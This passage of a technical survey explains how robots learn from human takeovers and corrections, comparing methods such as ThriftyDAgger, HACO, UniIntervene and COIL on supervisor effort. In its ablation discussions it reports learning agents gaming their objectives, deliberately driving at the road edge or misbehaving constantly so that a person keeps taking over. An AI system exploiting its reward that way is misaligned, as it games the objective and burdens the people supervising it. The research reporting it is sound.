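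But the HG-DAgger supervisor also had to watch the 97.1 steps the robot took by itself. Counting those brings the total to 117.4 steps, even if someone who is already watching can take over instantly. ThriftyDAgger then takes less human effort, unless a switch takes the equivalent of more than about 84 steps. It also produced the better robot, which succeeded on its own in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 57 for HG-DAgger.

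In a separate study, ten people each supervised three simulated robots for 350 steps. Between the robots' calls for help, they played a memory card game, which stood in for work that needs concentration. SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger are older methods in which the robot calls for help when it predicts that its action will differ from the person's.

| Method | Takeovers | Steps controlling a robot | Rings threaded | Card pairs found |
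|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger (person decides) | 10.6 | 198 | 5.1 | No game |
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 234 | 3.0 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 220 | 5.1 | 20.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 179 | 9.2 | 33.0 |

Participants using HG-DAgger did not play the card game because they had to monitor all three robots continuously. They controlled a robot for 57% of the session and watched for the other 43%. With ThriftyDAgger, they controlled a robot for 51% of the session and could play for most of the rest. They also reported less mental load and frustration than with HG-DAgger. Letting the robot decide when to ask for help isn't enough to prevent frustration, since SafeDAgger's constant calls also frustrated people.

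### One supervisor, many robots

Someone who doesn't have to watch can serve several robots. If each robot needs 5 minutes of help an hour, one supervisor could apparently look after twelve. The trouble is that calls bunch together. Suppose each robot works for 55 minutes on average before it calls, help takes 5 minutes on average, both times vary randomly (following exponential distributions), and robots that call while the supervisor is busy wait in line. Standard queueing theory then gives these averages:

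| Robots | Supervisor helping, per hour | Wait per call | Robots working at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 min | None | 0.9 |
| 3 | 15 min | 0.9 min | 2.7 |
| 6 | 29 min | 2.9 min | 5.2 |
| 12 | 50 min | 11.3 min | 9.3 |

With twelve robots, almost two are waiting for the supervisor at any moment. If the supervisor costs $20 an hour and each robot $10, an hour of robot work costs about $33 with one robot, $15.24 with six and $15.13 with twelve, so nearly all of the saving comes from the first six.

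The order in which robots get help matters too. Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, studied how to assign a few supervisors to a large fleet that shares one controller, so that every robot learns from each takeover. The rule they propose sends supervisors first to robots that have fallen or got stuck, then to those that are unsure what to do, and then to those at risk of failing. Early in training, though, it leaves the stuck robots idle, because the fleet learns when a supervisor steers a robot through a difficulty but not when the supervisor only puts it back on its feet.

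To compare such rules, they introduced a measure called return on human effort:

(M / N) × total reward / (1 + total time people spend helping),

where M is the number of people and N the number of robots. With 100 simulated robots, their rule scored up to 8.8 times as high as the alternatives.

The measure doesn't count the time a supervisor spends waiting for a call as a cost, and adding an idle supervisor can even raise the score. Suppose one supervisor and six robots complete 120 tasks in an hour, with 30 minutes of help. The score is (1/6) × 120 / 31, or 0.65. An idle second supervisor would double M, the number of supervisors, and raise the score to 1.29, although the wage bill would also double for the same 120 tasks. This doesn't matter when the number of people is the same for every rule, but a company shouldn't use the measure to decide how many people to hire. Tasks per paid hour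 is more useful for that decision, because it would fall from 120 to 60.

### One person per robot again

Hoque and colleagues wrote in 2022 that Amazon, Waymo and other companies already had remote operators helping robots that were stuck or at risk. Yet much of the research from 2025 and 2026 still uses HG-DAgger's arrangement of one person watching one robot.

Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, trained a delivery robot from scratch to drive down a corridor. The trained robot avoided 90% of the people who walked around it, compared with 45% for a robot that only imitated a similar amount of demonstration. In simulation, their method also completed more of the task than HACO, an older method that penalises takeovers. They report about 7 minutes of supervision, but this counts only the time the robot spent moving. The whole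 session took up to 15 minutes because of hardware and training software delays, and the supervisor presumably had to stay throughout. The 7 minutes also exclude the time of the people who had to walk in front of the robot so that it could learn to stop for them.

In Zhao and colleagues' 2026 experiments, the person controlled 12.2% of the steps when a robot learned to plug in a phone charger, 17.0% when it hung up snack packets and 65.3% when it aligned a piece of cloth. These were the lowest rates among the methods they compared. For the cloth, the supervisor spent about half as much time watching the robot as controlling it. For the charger, every minute of control came with about seven minutes of watching. The takeover rate therefore understates human effort most for the methods that need the fewest takeovers.

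### How good is a takeover?

This watching would be easier to justify if people took over promptly and then did the right thing. *Q-OIL* checked this in recordings of its eight supervisors, using a reference controller and an estimate of how far any action leaves the robot from success, both trained for each of the three tasks. By this estimate, the person's action was better than the robot's in 51.8 to 69.9% of cases, depending on the participant, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

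Longer stretches don't look much better. In 30.1% of takeovers, the robot ended up further from its goal than it was when the person stepped in. On average, a takeover action left the robot 3.16 times as many steps from success as the best available action would have. For ordinary human demonstrations, the figure was 1.91 times.

These figures probably understate people's performance somewhat, because the standard for comparison is itself a trained network and because takeovers begin in awkward positions. A person who wants to grasp an object from the left, for example, may first have to undo the robot's approach from the right. But the participants were used to operating robots remotely, so a typical household might do worse. A takeover still seems to be better evidence that something was wrong than of what the robot should have done.

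*Q-OIL* gives the robot a small bonus for trying what the person did during a takeover, but the task reward still determines what it learns in the end. The bonus must not count towards the moments before the takeover, or the robot would learn to get into trouble because a bonus follows. A two-armed robot trained with this method put a bottle in a backpack's side pocket in 50% of attempts, while the strongest alternative method never succeeded. The number of takeovers fell from 36 to 17, but the share of steps under human control fell only from 25.2% to 18.1%, so each takeover was apparently longer. Someone also put the bottle and backpack back by hand between attempts, and neither figure includes that work.

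### Takeovers that come too late

The same recordings show that people tend to step in after the robot's progress has stalled for a while, not at its first bad move. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* examines how this delay affects learning. If a supervisor grabs the wheel just before the car hits a tree, the car learns to avoid a tree at the last moment but doesn't learn to stay on the road.

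In one test, a simulated expert supervised a simulated humanoid because the humanoid is too difficult for people to control. With the same amount of training data at every level of delay, HG-DAgger earned a reward of 4,165 with short delays, 3,714 with average ones and 3,343 with long ones. Long delays also led to about three times as many early failures as short ones.

When real people supervised simulated driving, the delays arose without any prompting. Some people didn't react in time, and others waited to see whether the car would recover by itself. Supervisors may also trust a robot more as it improves, and so react later. If so, they would watch less well just as watching becomes nearly their whole job. Hart's point about the strain of boring monitoring suggests that the job wouldn't feel any easier.

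In the proposed remedy, LfDI, the person grades each delay on a four-point scale, from a minor mistake (1) to a crash they couldn't prevent (4). The software then learns which behaviour tends to precede a takeover, allowing for how much the person was tolerating at the time. On a simulated motorway, the car crashed or left the road in 34% of runs with LfDI, compared with 85% with HG-DAgger. The gains were much smaller at a roundabout and an intersection.

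This remedy takes more human effort, though. The motorway task involved over 2,200 takeovers, and if each grade took three seconds, grading would add nearly two hours. Using rough labels instead of the person's own grades still brought the failure rate down to 58%, which may be the better choice for a busy supervisor.

### An agent that steps in first

Two systems from 2026 use software for most takeovers. The first, *UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026), adds an agent that estimates at each step how close the robot is to finishing, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent uses the trend over the last eight steps, because a robot that is regripping an object may briefly look worse without being stuck. With the published settings, it intervenes roughly when average progress falls below 0.005 per step. It then searches a memory of earlier attempts for a similar difficulty, picks a promising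 state that the robot reached later in that attempt, and steers the robot towards it.

Deng and colleagues tested this on five tasks with a real arm, including inserting a memory module and folding a towel. Their baseline was HIL-SERL, a widely used method in which a person takes over from a robot that is learning by trial and error. With the agent, the share of steps under human control fell from 34.3% to 14.6%, and the success rate rose from 81% to 88%. But the agent first had to learn from recorded attempts that people had helped produce, and the 14.6% doesn't include that work.

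The agent's skills were fixed before the robot began to learn, so its help didn't adapt as the robot improved. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene++*, replaced it with an agent that learns alongside the robot. At each decision it chooses between three options:

- letting the robot continue
- steering the arm back to the path of a successful demonstration
- running a program of movements and grips written around the task

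The agent occasionally withholds help for a while to see how the robot performs without it. If the robot does well several times in a row, these periods get longer.

| Method | Steps under human control | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 54.03% | 83.67% |
| UniIntervene | 18.84% | 83.67% |
| AutoSERL (recovery based on one demonstration) | 14.29% | 73.67% |
| UniIntervene++ | 0.77% | 89.67% |

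Software, or in rare cases a person, still controlled 56% of the steps instead of the learning robot. When Lin and colleagues removed the task program, the robot never succeeded at either of the two tasks they tried. The comparison should also include the time spent preparing the program, which they don't report.

The baseline, HIL-SERL, needed human control for 30.5% of the steps when learning to wipe a whiteboard in the first paper and 63.11% in the second, although the same group used the same type of arm in both. The setup or the supervisor's habits must have differed, so the exact size of the reduction is uncertain. But a fall from 54% to below 1% is far too large for such differences to explain.

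It is less clear how much the supervisor's total time fell. On the longest task, moving a ring, training took 131 minutes and people controlled the robot for 0.30% of the steps, or about 24 seconds. At HIL-SERL's rate of 39.15%, they would have controlled it for 51 minutes. But a person was still responsible for stopping the robot if it did something unsafe, and neither team measured how long anyone spent watching. If someone had to stay throughout, both methods occupied them for 131 minutes. Neither team reports who put the ring or the towel back after each attempt.

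The remaining takeovers in *UniIntervene++* came mostly early in training, so a supervisor might be able to leave after the first part, though nobody has tested this yet. In both 2026 systems, a person still has to notice danger. For the supervisor to leave safely, the robot would have to recognise danger by itself and wait in a safe position until someone came, much as ThriftyDAgger's robots paused and called for help. At 24 seconds of help in over two hours, one person could then serve dozens of robots.

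## Penalising human effort inside the learning objective

A robot may also learn to need less help if its learning objective penalises the effort people spend helping it. This effort penalty is usually a measure of the person's effort multiplied by an effort weight λ. The penalty can serve two quite different purposes.

An effort penalty can be part of the robot's model of the person. Suppose someone wants a robot to carry their coffee lower. Each centimetre is worth θ to them, and pushing the arm down by d centimetres carries an effort penalty of λd². Their net benefit, θd − λd², is largest when d = θ/(2λ). With λ = 2, someone who cares a lot (θ = 8) pushes the arm down by 2 centimetres, while someone who hardly cares (θ = 2) pushes it down by half a centimetre. Because people push only as far as the benefit justifies the effort, the robot can estimate how much they care from how far they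 push.

An effort penalty can also make the robot rely less on people. Suppose one plan gets a task reward of 10 but takes 3 units of human effort, while another gets 8 and takes none. With an effort weight of 0.5, the plan that needs help scores higher, 8.5 to 8. With an effort weight of 1, it scores only 7, so the robot should choose the plan that needs no help.

### From a push to new reward weights

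Losey and colleagues start from a reward in which the penalty could do both jobs:

r = θ·φ − λ‖u_h‖².

Here φ lists the features of the motion at one moment, and θ stands for the reward weights, written ω in earlier sections. The person's action, u_h, is the set of torques their push produces at the robot's joints. The formula squares u_h, so a push twice as hard incurs four times the penalty. Losey and colleagues could have treated effort as one more feature, but they write it separately to emphasise that the robot should not rely on human guidance.

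To maximise this reward exactly, the robot would have to predict future pushes and plan around them, which takes far too long for an arm in motion. It therefore plans as if nobody were going to touch it, and uses each push only as evidence. Because it never expects help, it can't plan to exploit help or to avoid it, for example by carrying the cup out of reach. The penalty thus has no direct influence on the robot's plans and serves only to describe the person.

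The robot works backwards from the push to the weights in four steps:

1. It turns the push into a whole trajectory. If ξ_r is the robot's planned path, the path the person seems to intend is ξ_h = ξ_r + μA⁻¹U_h. U_h contains the push at the current moment and zeros at all other times. The matrix A⁻¹ spreads the push smoothly along the path while keeping both ends fixed, and μ sets the size of the bend.
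2. It replaces effort with distance. A harder push bends the path further, so ‖ξ_h − ξ_r‖² can stand in for ‖u_h‖². The probability that a person with weights θ intends ξ_h is then proportional to exp(θ·Φ(ξ_h) − λ‖ξ_h − ξ_r‖²), where Φ adds up the features over the whole path. This is the noisy choice model with an extra charge for straying from the robot's plan.
3. It approximates the total. To get an actual probability, the robot would have to divide by the sum of this expression over every path the person might have intended. Losey and colleagues approximate that sum from the robot's own path, which gives exp(θ·(Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r)) − λ‖ξ_h − ξ_r‖²).
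4. It looks for the most probable weights, assuming that they are probably close to its old estimate. After a single push, it maximises θ·(Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r)) − ‖θ − θ_old‖²/(2α), where a larger α allows bigger changes.

Setting the derivative to zero gives the update rule:

θ ← θ + α(Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r)).

If the intended path has more of some feature than the robot's path, the weight of that feature goes up.

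The effort weight λ drops out of the simplified rule because, after step 3, it appears only in λ‖ξ_h − ξ_r‖², which is the same for every candidate θ and so doesn't affect which one scores best. This is true only because of the approximation, since the exact sum in step 3 depends on θ and λ together. In the coffee example, where the exact calculation is easy, a push of 2 centimetres gives an estimate of 4λ for θ. That is 2 if the person's effort weight is 0.5, and 8 if it is 2. The simplified rule makes the same update in both cases, so the designer has to account for the effort weight through the choice of α.

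The strength of the push still matters, because a harder push bends the path further and usually changes the features more. The push's unintended effects also matter. Suppose a push raises the total for closeness to the table from 4 to 7 but tilts the cup, so that levelness falls from 9 to 8. With α = 0.1, the weight on closeness rises by 0.3 and the weight on levelness falls by 0.1, although the person did not mean that spilling is acceptable. Losey and colleagues' alternative rule updates only the weight of the feature that changed most, so it would leave the weight on levelness unchanged.

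### Did people push less?

Ten people physically corrected a real robot arm that was carrying a cup at the wrong angle, too high above a table, or over a laptop. When the robot learned from their pushes, they used significantly less force and spent less time pushing than with a conventional controller that returns to its old path after each push. They also rated the learning robot 5.10 out of 7 for understanding what they wanted, compared with 1.70 for the conventional one, but did not find it more predictable.

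A large difference was almost certain here, because the conventional controller can't learn. A simulation offers a fairer comparison by testing the learning robot against one that bends the rest of its path after each push but doesn't learn the reason for the push. The learning robot avoided the laptop after four corrections, while the other needed more corrections and more effort from the simulated person.

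The penalty is based on the assumption that people limit their effort without being told to. The experiment with real people also can't test this assumption, because Losey and colleagues showed participants the desired motion and told them to achieve it with as little interaction as possible.

Updating one feature at a time should save effort too, since the person has fewer unintended changes to undo. In simulation, a clumsy person had to correct the robot at an average of 3.56 moments with this rule, compared with 5.24 when the robot updated every feature. But when twelve real people tried both rules, neither force nor interaction time differed significantly. With one-at-a-time updates, participants did report less need to undo mistakes, and the robot made fewer updates in the wrong direction. The robot also learned better with this rule when two weights were wrong at the start, but when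 only the distance to the table was wrong, it learned that distance less accurately.

### Effort in the decision to take over

A similar description works for a supervisor who decides whether to take control. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, give the example of a robot moving quickly towards a jar at the edge of a counter. A person is more likely to step in if the jar is glass than if it is plastic, because the damage would be worse. Their formula for this is

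P(takeover) = N(gain − c).

The gain is how much better the person's action would be than the one they expect from the robot, c is the effort of stepping in, and N is the cumulative normal curve, which rises from 0 to 1. Unlike λ in the update for pushes, c stays in the calculation and affects what the robot can learn when the person does not step in.

Suppose the robot assigns equal probability to its action being fine (taking over would gain 0) or bad (taking over would gain 2). The person doesn't take over.

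| Effort of stepping in, c | Chance of a takeover if the action was fine | Chance if it was bad | Robot's belief that it was fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 84% | 84% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 16% | 54% |

When stepping in is easy, the absence of a takeover is good evidence that the person was satisfied, but when it is hard, the robot learns almost nothing from that absence because the person may have put up with a mistake.

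In four simulated tasks, Korkmaz and Bıyık's method matched or beat the alternatives with the same number of interventions. The test favoured the method because the simulated people decided when to intervene using the same formula the method uses. The researchers adjusted c to keep takeovers below 30% of steps, rather than basing it on anyone's actual effort.

### Charging the robot for takeovers

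Describing a supervisor's reluctance does not make the robot call on them less. For that, the penalty has to affect how the robot chooses its actions. Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, do this for simulated driving with a method called HACO. A person watches the car and takes the wheel when necessary, and the agent, the software that is learning to drive, maximises the average of

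Q(s, a) + H(π) − Q_int(s, a),

where s is the situation and a is an action.

Q estimates how well an action matches what the person wants. The agent receives no reward for progress or safety. Whenever the person takes over, the software raises the value of the person's action, lowers the value of the action the agent had proposed, and then passes these values back to the situations that led there. H measures the variety of the agent's actions and is included so that the agent explores what the person allows. Q_int is the total takeover cost the agent can expect from now on, with later costs counting for less.

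The cost of one takeover is

C = 1 − cos(agent's action, person's action).

The cosine of the angle between two arrows is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. In these examples, an action consists of steering and acceleration, and braking is negative acceleration.

| Agent's action | Person's action | Cosine | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
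| Full throttle (0, 1) | Full brake (0, −1) | −1 | 2 |
| Full throttle (0, 1) | Hard steering (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| Moderate turn with throttle (0.6, 0.8) | Sharper turn, less throttle (0.8, 0.6) | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| Gentle brake (0, −0.1) | Full brake (0, −1) | 1 | 0 |

The last row shows a weakness. The cosine ignores the vectors' lengths, so an agent that barely brakes in an emergency receives no penalty when the person brakes hard.

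The penalty also applies only to the first step of each takeover, so a rescue that lasts a second can be penalised as much as one that lasts a minute. It measures how strongly the agent and the person disagreed when the person stepped in, which is only loosely related to how much work the person then had to do.

HACO still learned quickly. Training took 30,000 steps, or about 50 minutes, and the person controlled 8,316 of them. The trained car reached its destination on 83% of unfamiliar routes without help. An agent that learned by ordinary trial and error reached 82%, but needed a million steps and had about 2,760 collisions in training, compared with about 30 for HACO.

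### The boundary and the parked car

Li and colleagues also ran ablations, experiments that remove or change one part of a method to see what that part contributes. The table shows how the cars performed afterwards without a supervisor.

| Version | Reward in tests | Collisions per route | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 349.25 | 0.79 | 83% |
| No takeover penalty | 84.77 | 1.07 | 0% |
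| Flat charge of 1 per takeover | 23.23 | 0.42 | 0% |
| Person takes over less often, for longer | 220.03 | 0.867 | 39.7% |

Without the penalty, the agent drove straight at the edge of the road. This behaviour followed from its objective, because Q describes the combined driving of the agent and the person. Suppose the person's driving has a value of 10 and the agent's own cautious driving has a value of 7. Heading for the edge makes the person take over, so it leads to the value of 10. Staying on the road is better for the agent's objective only if the penalty for a takeover is more than 3. In the tests, nobody was there to take over, so the car drove off the road.

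With the flat charge, the agent never left its starting point. Li and colleagues attribute this to human reaction time. If the car drifts towards a traffic cone, the agent may already be steering away by the time the person grabs the wheel, so the flat charge punishes the action that would have avoided the cone. The cosine cost would be close to zero here, because the agent and the person are steering the same way. When good and bad driving incur the same charge, the agent can't learn to tell them apart, and staying put probably incurred the lowest charge of anything it found.

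Li and colleagues ran each ablation only once because human time was limited, although two complete failures are unlikely to be due to chance. The ablations measure how the car drove afterwards, so they don't show how much the penalty reduced the number of times the supervisor had to take over.

HACO penalises takeovers to spare people effort, but the last row of the table shows that it learned best from a person who took over often and briefly. A supervisor who tried to save effort by stepping in less would have ended up with a car that failed on most routes.

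### Weights, caps and earlier blame

HACO subtracts the takeover cost from the value of matching the person. It has no adjustable weight between the two, although they have no natural common unit. *HAIM-DRL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2024) keeps the cosine cost and adds a weight β, which serves the same purpose as the effort weight λ. A higher β should make the agent rely less on takeovers, but the ablations only compare results with and without the penalty. *HAIM-DRL* also penalises the agent for disrupting the cars behind it, for instance by braking sharply, so the objective accounts for other drivers as well as the supervisor.

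The person controlled 7,759 of 30,000 steps with HAIM-DRL and 8,369 with HACO. This 7% reduction could be due to chance, because the counts varied by about 460 steps between runs and each method had only three runs. Huang and colleagues also repeated both of the failed ablations. Again the agent without a penalty drove at the boundary and the one with a flat penalty stood still, each with a success rate of 2%. With infrequent takeovers, the success rate was 39.7%, the same as in the HACO paper, which is surprising for single runs with different drivers.

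A fixed penalty can work, though. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses a reward of −1 for the step just before a takeover and 0 for every other step, with no task reward. With this reward, a real robot arm learned to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres, and it succeeded every time after 20 minutes of training, including resets. A robot trained the same way to unfold a cloth succeeded 95% of the time.

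RLIF penalises an action that the robot carried out before the person stepped in, while HACO penalises the action that the person overruled. RLIF's robots can also start with a little earlier data about the task. Either difference might explain why they didn't freeze, but the tasks and learning algorithms also differed, and no experiment separates these explanations.

When avoiding takeovers is the robot's entire objective, the result depends heavily on why people take over. In a simulated task with a robotic hand and a pen, success averaged 78% when the simulated supervisor took over because the robot's action was worse than the supervisor's, and 35% when takeovers were random. Inattention would also be a problem, because a supervisor who has stopped watching gives the robot the same perfect score as one who is satisfied.

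*Res-HIL* (2026) accounts for slow human reactions by spreading the penalty for a takeover over several steps before it. The last step gets the largest penalty and earlier ones get less, since they are less likely to have caused the problem. The method penalises only the first few takeovers in an attempt, so that the penalties don't outweigh the reward for finishing the task.

Suppose success adds 1 to the score and the three steps before a takeover carry penalties of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.025, or 0.175 per takeover. An attempt with ten takeovers would lose 1.75 and end with a negative score even if it succeeded. If only the first three takeovers count, the loss is 0.525 and a successful attempt still has a positive score. But the other seven takeovers then carry no penalty, although the supervisor probably minds the tenth more than the first.

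### Learning without a separate penalty

HACO's three developers later helped build a method with no separate takeover cost, described in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (Peng, Mo and colleagues, 2025). The method assigns a value of +1 to the person's action during a takeover and −1 to the action the agent proposed instead, then spreads these values to the rest of the agent's experience. In the same situation, the agent can get the +1 only by doing what the person did, so it does not need to make the person take over.

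Using +1 and −1 as rewards, the more obvious approach, failed in a preliminary experiment. Learning from a reward requires data on what happened after the action. The car never carries out an action that the person overrules, so the software can't apply the −1. The only reward left was +1 for every step under human control, and the agent learned to misbehave constantly, which kept the person driving. An agent trained with HACO without its penalty prompts human takeovers in the same way, by heading for the edge of the road.

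When Peng and colleagues compared the two methods with a keyboard instead of a steering wheel, the new one also did far better.

| | HACO | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Steps under human control | 48% | 37% |
| Success rate in tests | 13.9% | 85.7% |
| Stress rating (5 is least stressful) | 2.3 | 4.7 |

HACO achieved 83% in its original experiments, so its performance seems to depend a lot on the controls or the person using them. The comparison doesn't show that a takeover penalty is harmful, because the new method also draws each training batch equally from human and agent data and makes the agent's actions less random.

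Peng and colleagues removed the randomness partly because people said it made supervision exhausting. A car that twitches from side to side is hard to monitor and correct. HACO's penalty doesn't include this strain, since it applies only when the person takes over, however tense the agent's driving makes them between takeovers.

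## How the penalty depends on who gives the feedback

Pushing takes more effort for some people than for others, so two people who push equally hard can care by very different amounts. In the coffee example, the best push is x = θ/(2λ), where θ is how much the person cares and λ is their effort weight. A robot that feels a push of size x should therefore infer θ = 2λx. The three people in this table all push with size 1.

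| Person's effort weight λ | How much they care, θ | What a robot that assumes λ = 1 infers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (strong) | 1 | 2 |
| 1 (average) | 2 | 2 |
| 2 (frail) | 4 | 2 |

The robot gives the strong person twice as much weight as it should and the frail person half as much.

This error is harmless if the robot serves one person and every movement is equally hard for them, because all their weights shrink by the same factor and the robot's plan depends only on the ratios between weights. But suppose a strong person and a frail person in the same household disagree about how high the robot should carry the coffee, and both care equally (θ = 4). The strong person pushes with a size of 4 and the frail person with a size of 1. The robot infers weights of 8 and 2, so it favors the strong person's preference.

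The inferred ratios can also be wrong for a single person. Someone with a sore shoulder might have an effort weight of 2 for lifting the arm and 0.5 for pushing it sideways. If they care equally about height and about distance from the laptop, the robot will infer that distance matters four times as much. And if a person's effort weight doubles as they tire, their pushes halve, and the robot infers that they care less than before.

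Raising λ is not enough to account for unpractised users. They may find each push harder, which is a reason to infer more from it, but they also push less precisely, which is a reason to infer less. A higher λ alone would amplify their accidental tilts of the cup along with the changes they intended.

In the simplified update that Losey and colleagues use, which has no λ, the learning rate α contains the assumption about the person's strength. Suppose α is 0.1, a weight has to rise by 1, and each push changes the feature by the size of the push. If all three people have θ = 4 and each person's pushes stay equally hard, the strong person needs two or three pushes, the average person five and the frail person ten. Each person's total effort penalty is about the same, because the frail person's pushes are gentler. But the frail person has to make more corrections and put up with the wrong motion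 for longer.

A designer could compensate by making α proportional to λ. In the derivation, however, α represents how far the true weights might be from the robot's first estimate, which doesn't depend on anyone's physical strength. A designer who tunes α on young volunteers is also choosing an effort weight, probably without noticing.

### People correct a good robot sooner

How much people correct also depends on the robot. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 60 people each watched a robot arm put 64 coloured shapes into matching holes. They could push the arm whenever they saw fit. The robot was set to succeed in 25% of trials for half of the participants and in 75% for the other half. The researchers also varied how clearly the robot's movements revealed its goal. They told participants that the robot was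 learning from them, but it was following a fixed script.

| | Incompetent robot | Competent robot |
|---|---|---|
| Planned failures that people did not correct | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Planned successes that people corrected anyway | 2.0% | 9.8% |
| Corrections per person in 64 trials | 47 | 18 |

The researchers suggest that people held the competent robot to a higher standard and gave the incompetent one the benefit of the doubt. They had expected people to trust the competent robot and leave it alone. When people stepped in fits their explanation. Unless the robot's movements disguised its goal, people stepped in with about 15% of the path left when the robot was competent and 4 to 5% when it was not.

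The result for missed corrections is less certain, because the published rates don't match the number of corrections listed in the paper. People with the incompetent robot saw 1,440 planned failures and 480 planned successes. At the published rates, they would have made about 1,290 corrections, but the paper lists 1,411. Swapping the two robots' missed-correction rates gives 1,409. For the competent robot, the published rates give 608 corrections and the swapped rates give 567, while the paper lists 539. The two missed-correction rates may therefore be reversed in the paper. If so, people overlooked more of the competent robot's failures, as the researchers had predicted. The rates of needless corrections fit the counts better as published.

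Wang and colleagues also tested whether people trade effort against precision, as the models assume. They measured effort by the torque a person applied over the whole correction, and precision by how close the shape ended up to the right position. Effort and precision were positively correlated in all six combinations of competence and movement style, but only weakly, at 0.01 to 0.18. Even the highest correlation explains only about 3% of the variation in rank. By a rough calculation, only two of the six are distinguishable from zero, both with the incompetent robot.

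This only weakly supports the models, but it isn't strong evidence against them either, because a shape heading for a distant wrong hole needs a longer push than one that will narrowly miss the right hole, however careful the person is.

An effort weight estimated with one robot may therefore not apply to another, or to the same robot after it has improved. If people start to step in at smaller errors because their standards have risen, the robot could wrongly infer that stepping in has become easier for them.

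### The price of a teacher

When a robot plans whom to ask for what, it needs effort weights that vary with the person and the request. *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning* introduces COIL, a planner that borrows its mathematics from the facility location problem. In this problem, a company chooses where to open warehouses so that it can serve every customer at the lowest total cost. It pays for each warehouse it opens and for each delivery from it.

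For COIL, the customers are tasks and the warehouses are ways of getting tasks done. Asking the person to do a task serves only that task. Asking them to teach a skill usually has a higher cost, but the skill can serve every similar task later. Before settling on a plan, COIL also calculates how much knowing the person's preference would lower the plan's cost on average, and it asks for the preference if the saving exceeds the cost of asking. COIL uses an approximate method that is fast even for long lists of tasks.

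In the main simulation, the robot had to deliver 15 objects of up to nine types. An attempt by the robot cost 10, a preference request 20 and a task done by the person 80. The cost of teaching depended on the teacher. The last column, calculated from these costs, shows how many objects of one type are needed for teaching to cost less than leaving them all to the person.

| Simulated teacher | Cost of teaching | Requests to be taught | Tasks left to the person | Objects needed |
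|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 50 | 4.43 | 2.43 | 2 |
| Intermediate | 100 | 4.13 | 2.77 | 2 |
| Novice | 200 | 0.37 | 13.2 | 4 |

The jump in the last row occurs because few types appeared four times among 15 objects. With the experienced teacher, a single object costs 80 either way (50 + 20 + 10), so neither option is better for the planner. The other methods in the test requested teaching for nearly seven skills and had the same total cost.

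The researchers chose these costs partly by intuition, without measuring them. To justify assigning demonstrations a higher cost than preference requests, they cite the study by Koppol, Admoni and Simmons, although it found demonstrations relatively undemanding. The novice's cost of 200 is a guess, made without observing any novices.

If COIL treats an intermediate teacher as a novice, the average total rises from about 840 to 1,120, because the person does nearly everything by hand. If it treats a novice as an intermediate teacher, the average total rises from about 1,160 to 1,250. In this simulation, then, overestimating the difficulty of teaching raises the total about three times as much as underestimating it does.

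COIL can correct some wrong assumptions as it works. When the robot fails to learn a skill, COIL lowers its estimate of the chance that teaching will succeed and assigns similar tasks to the person. But it doesn't update the cost of teaching. A novice teacher might find the fifth lesson half as hard as the first, but a planner that sets the cost at 200 every time will rarely request even one lesson, so the novice gets little practice.

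### Help requests for novices and experts

A robot can also account for expertise by learning whose help works. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* trains a tunnel-exploring robot to decide when to alert an operator, who can then mark a point on the map for the robot to drive to. The training data came from 134 simulated missions.

The simulated operators imitate 27 people from an earlier study by the same group, *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026). Novices in that study intervened early, while intermediate and expert operators waited until the robot met an obstacle. Experts guided the robot away from trouble and were consistent about where they placed their points. Novices and intermediate operators often placed theirs badly, which caused detours.

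The table compares the learned policy with a simple rule that sends an alert whenever the robot barely moves or stops covering new ground. The number of alerts is estimated by dividing the area explored by the area per alert.

| Simulated operator | Alerts from | Area explored | Recovery time | Alerts per mission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Simple rule | 199 m² | 71 s | About 24 |
| Expert | Learned policy | 232 m² | 29 s | About 11 |
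| Novice | Simple rule | 190 m² | 101 s | About 40 |
| Novice | Learned policy | 217 m² | 41 s | About 13 |

Under the simple rule, the novice gets far more alerts than the expert, presumably because poor guidance soon leaves the robot stuck again. The learned policy nearly closes this gap, but even with it, the novice explores less than the expert.

The learned policy has no effort weight, however. The robot loses 1 point if an alert leads to no progress, or if nobody answers and the robot gets moving by itself. It earns between 6 and 11 points when an alert leads to help and then to progress, however tired the operator is. The policy therefore adapts to how useful a person's help is, but not to how hard they find it to give.

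The comparison of novices with experts took place only in simulation, where operators respond immediately. The physical test had 20 participants, mostly novices, who supervised a four-legged Spot robot outdoors while checking its photographs of objects. The learned policy sent 10.7 alerts in ten minutes, and the simple rule sent 17.0. Average workload on the NASA-TLX was 39.5 with the learned policy, 43.8 with the simple rule and 51.5 with no alerts. Workload was highest without alerts because participants had to keep checking whether the robot was stuck. A penalty that suppressed all requests would therefore have made the job harder for these participants.

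Some of a novice's difficulty comes from how the robot words its request. *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (Ekpo, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) tested this in an online game in which people drove robots, repaired them or fetched objects for them. Everyone received requests written by other participants, but only some could see extra information, such as labels on the robot's parts. Those who could see it succeeded 76.2% of the time, compared with 47.9% for the others, who also reported a higher workload.

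In the repair task, people without labels did better when the request described a part's shape or colour as well as naming it. A robot that responded to their failures by raising their effort weight would stop asking them, even though it could have described the part.

### Estimating a person's effort weight

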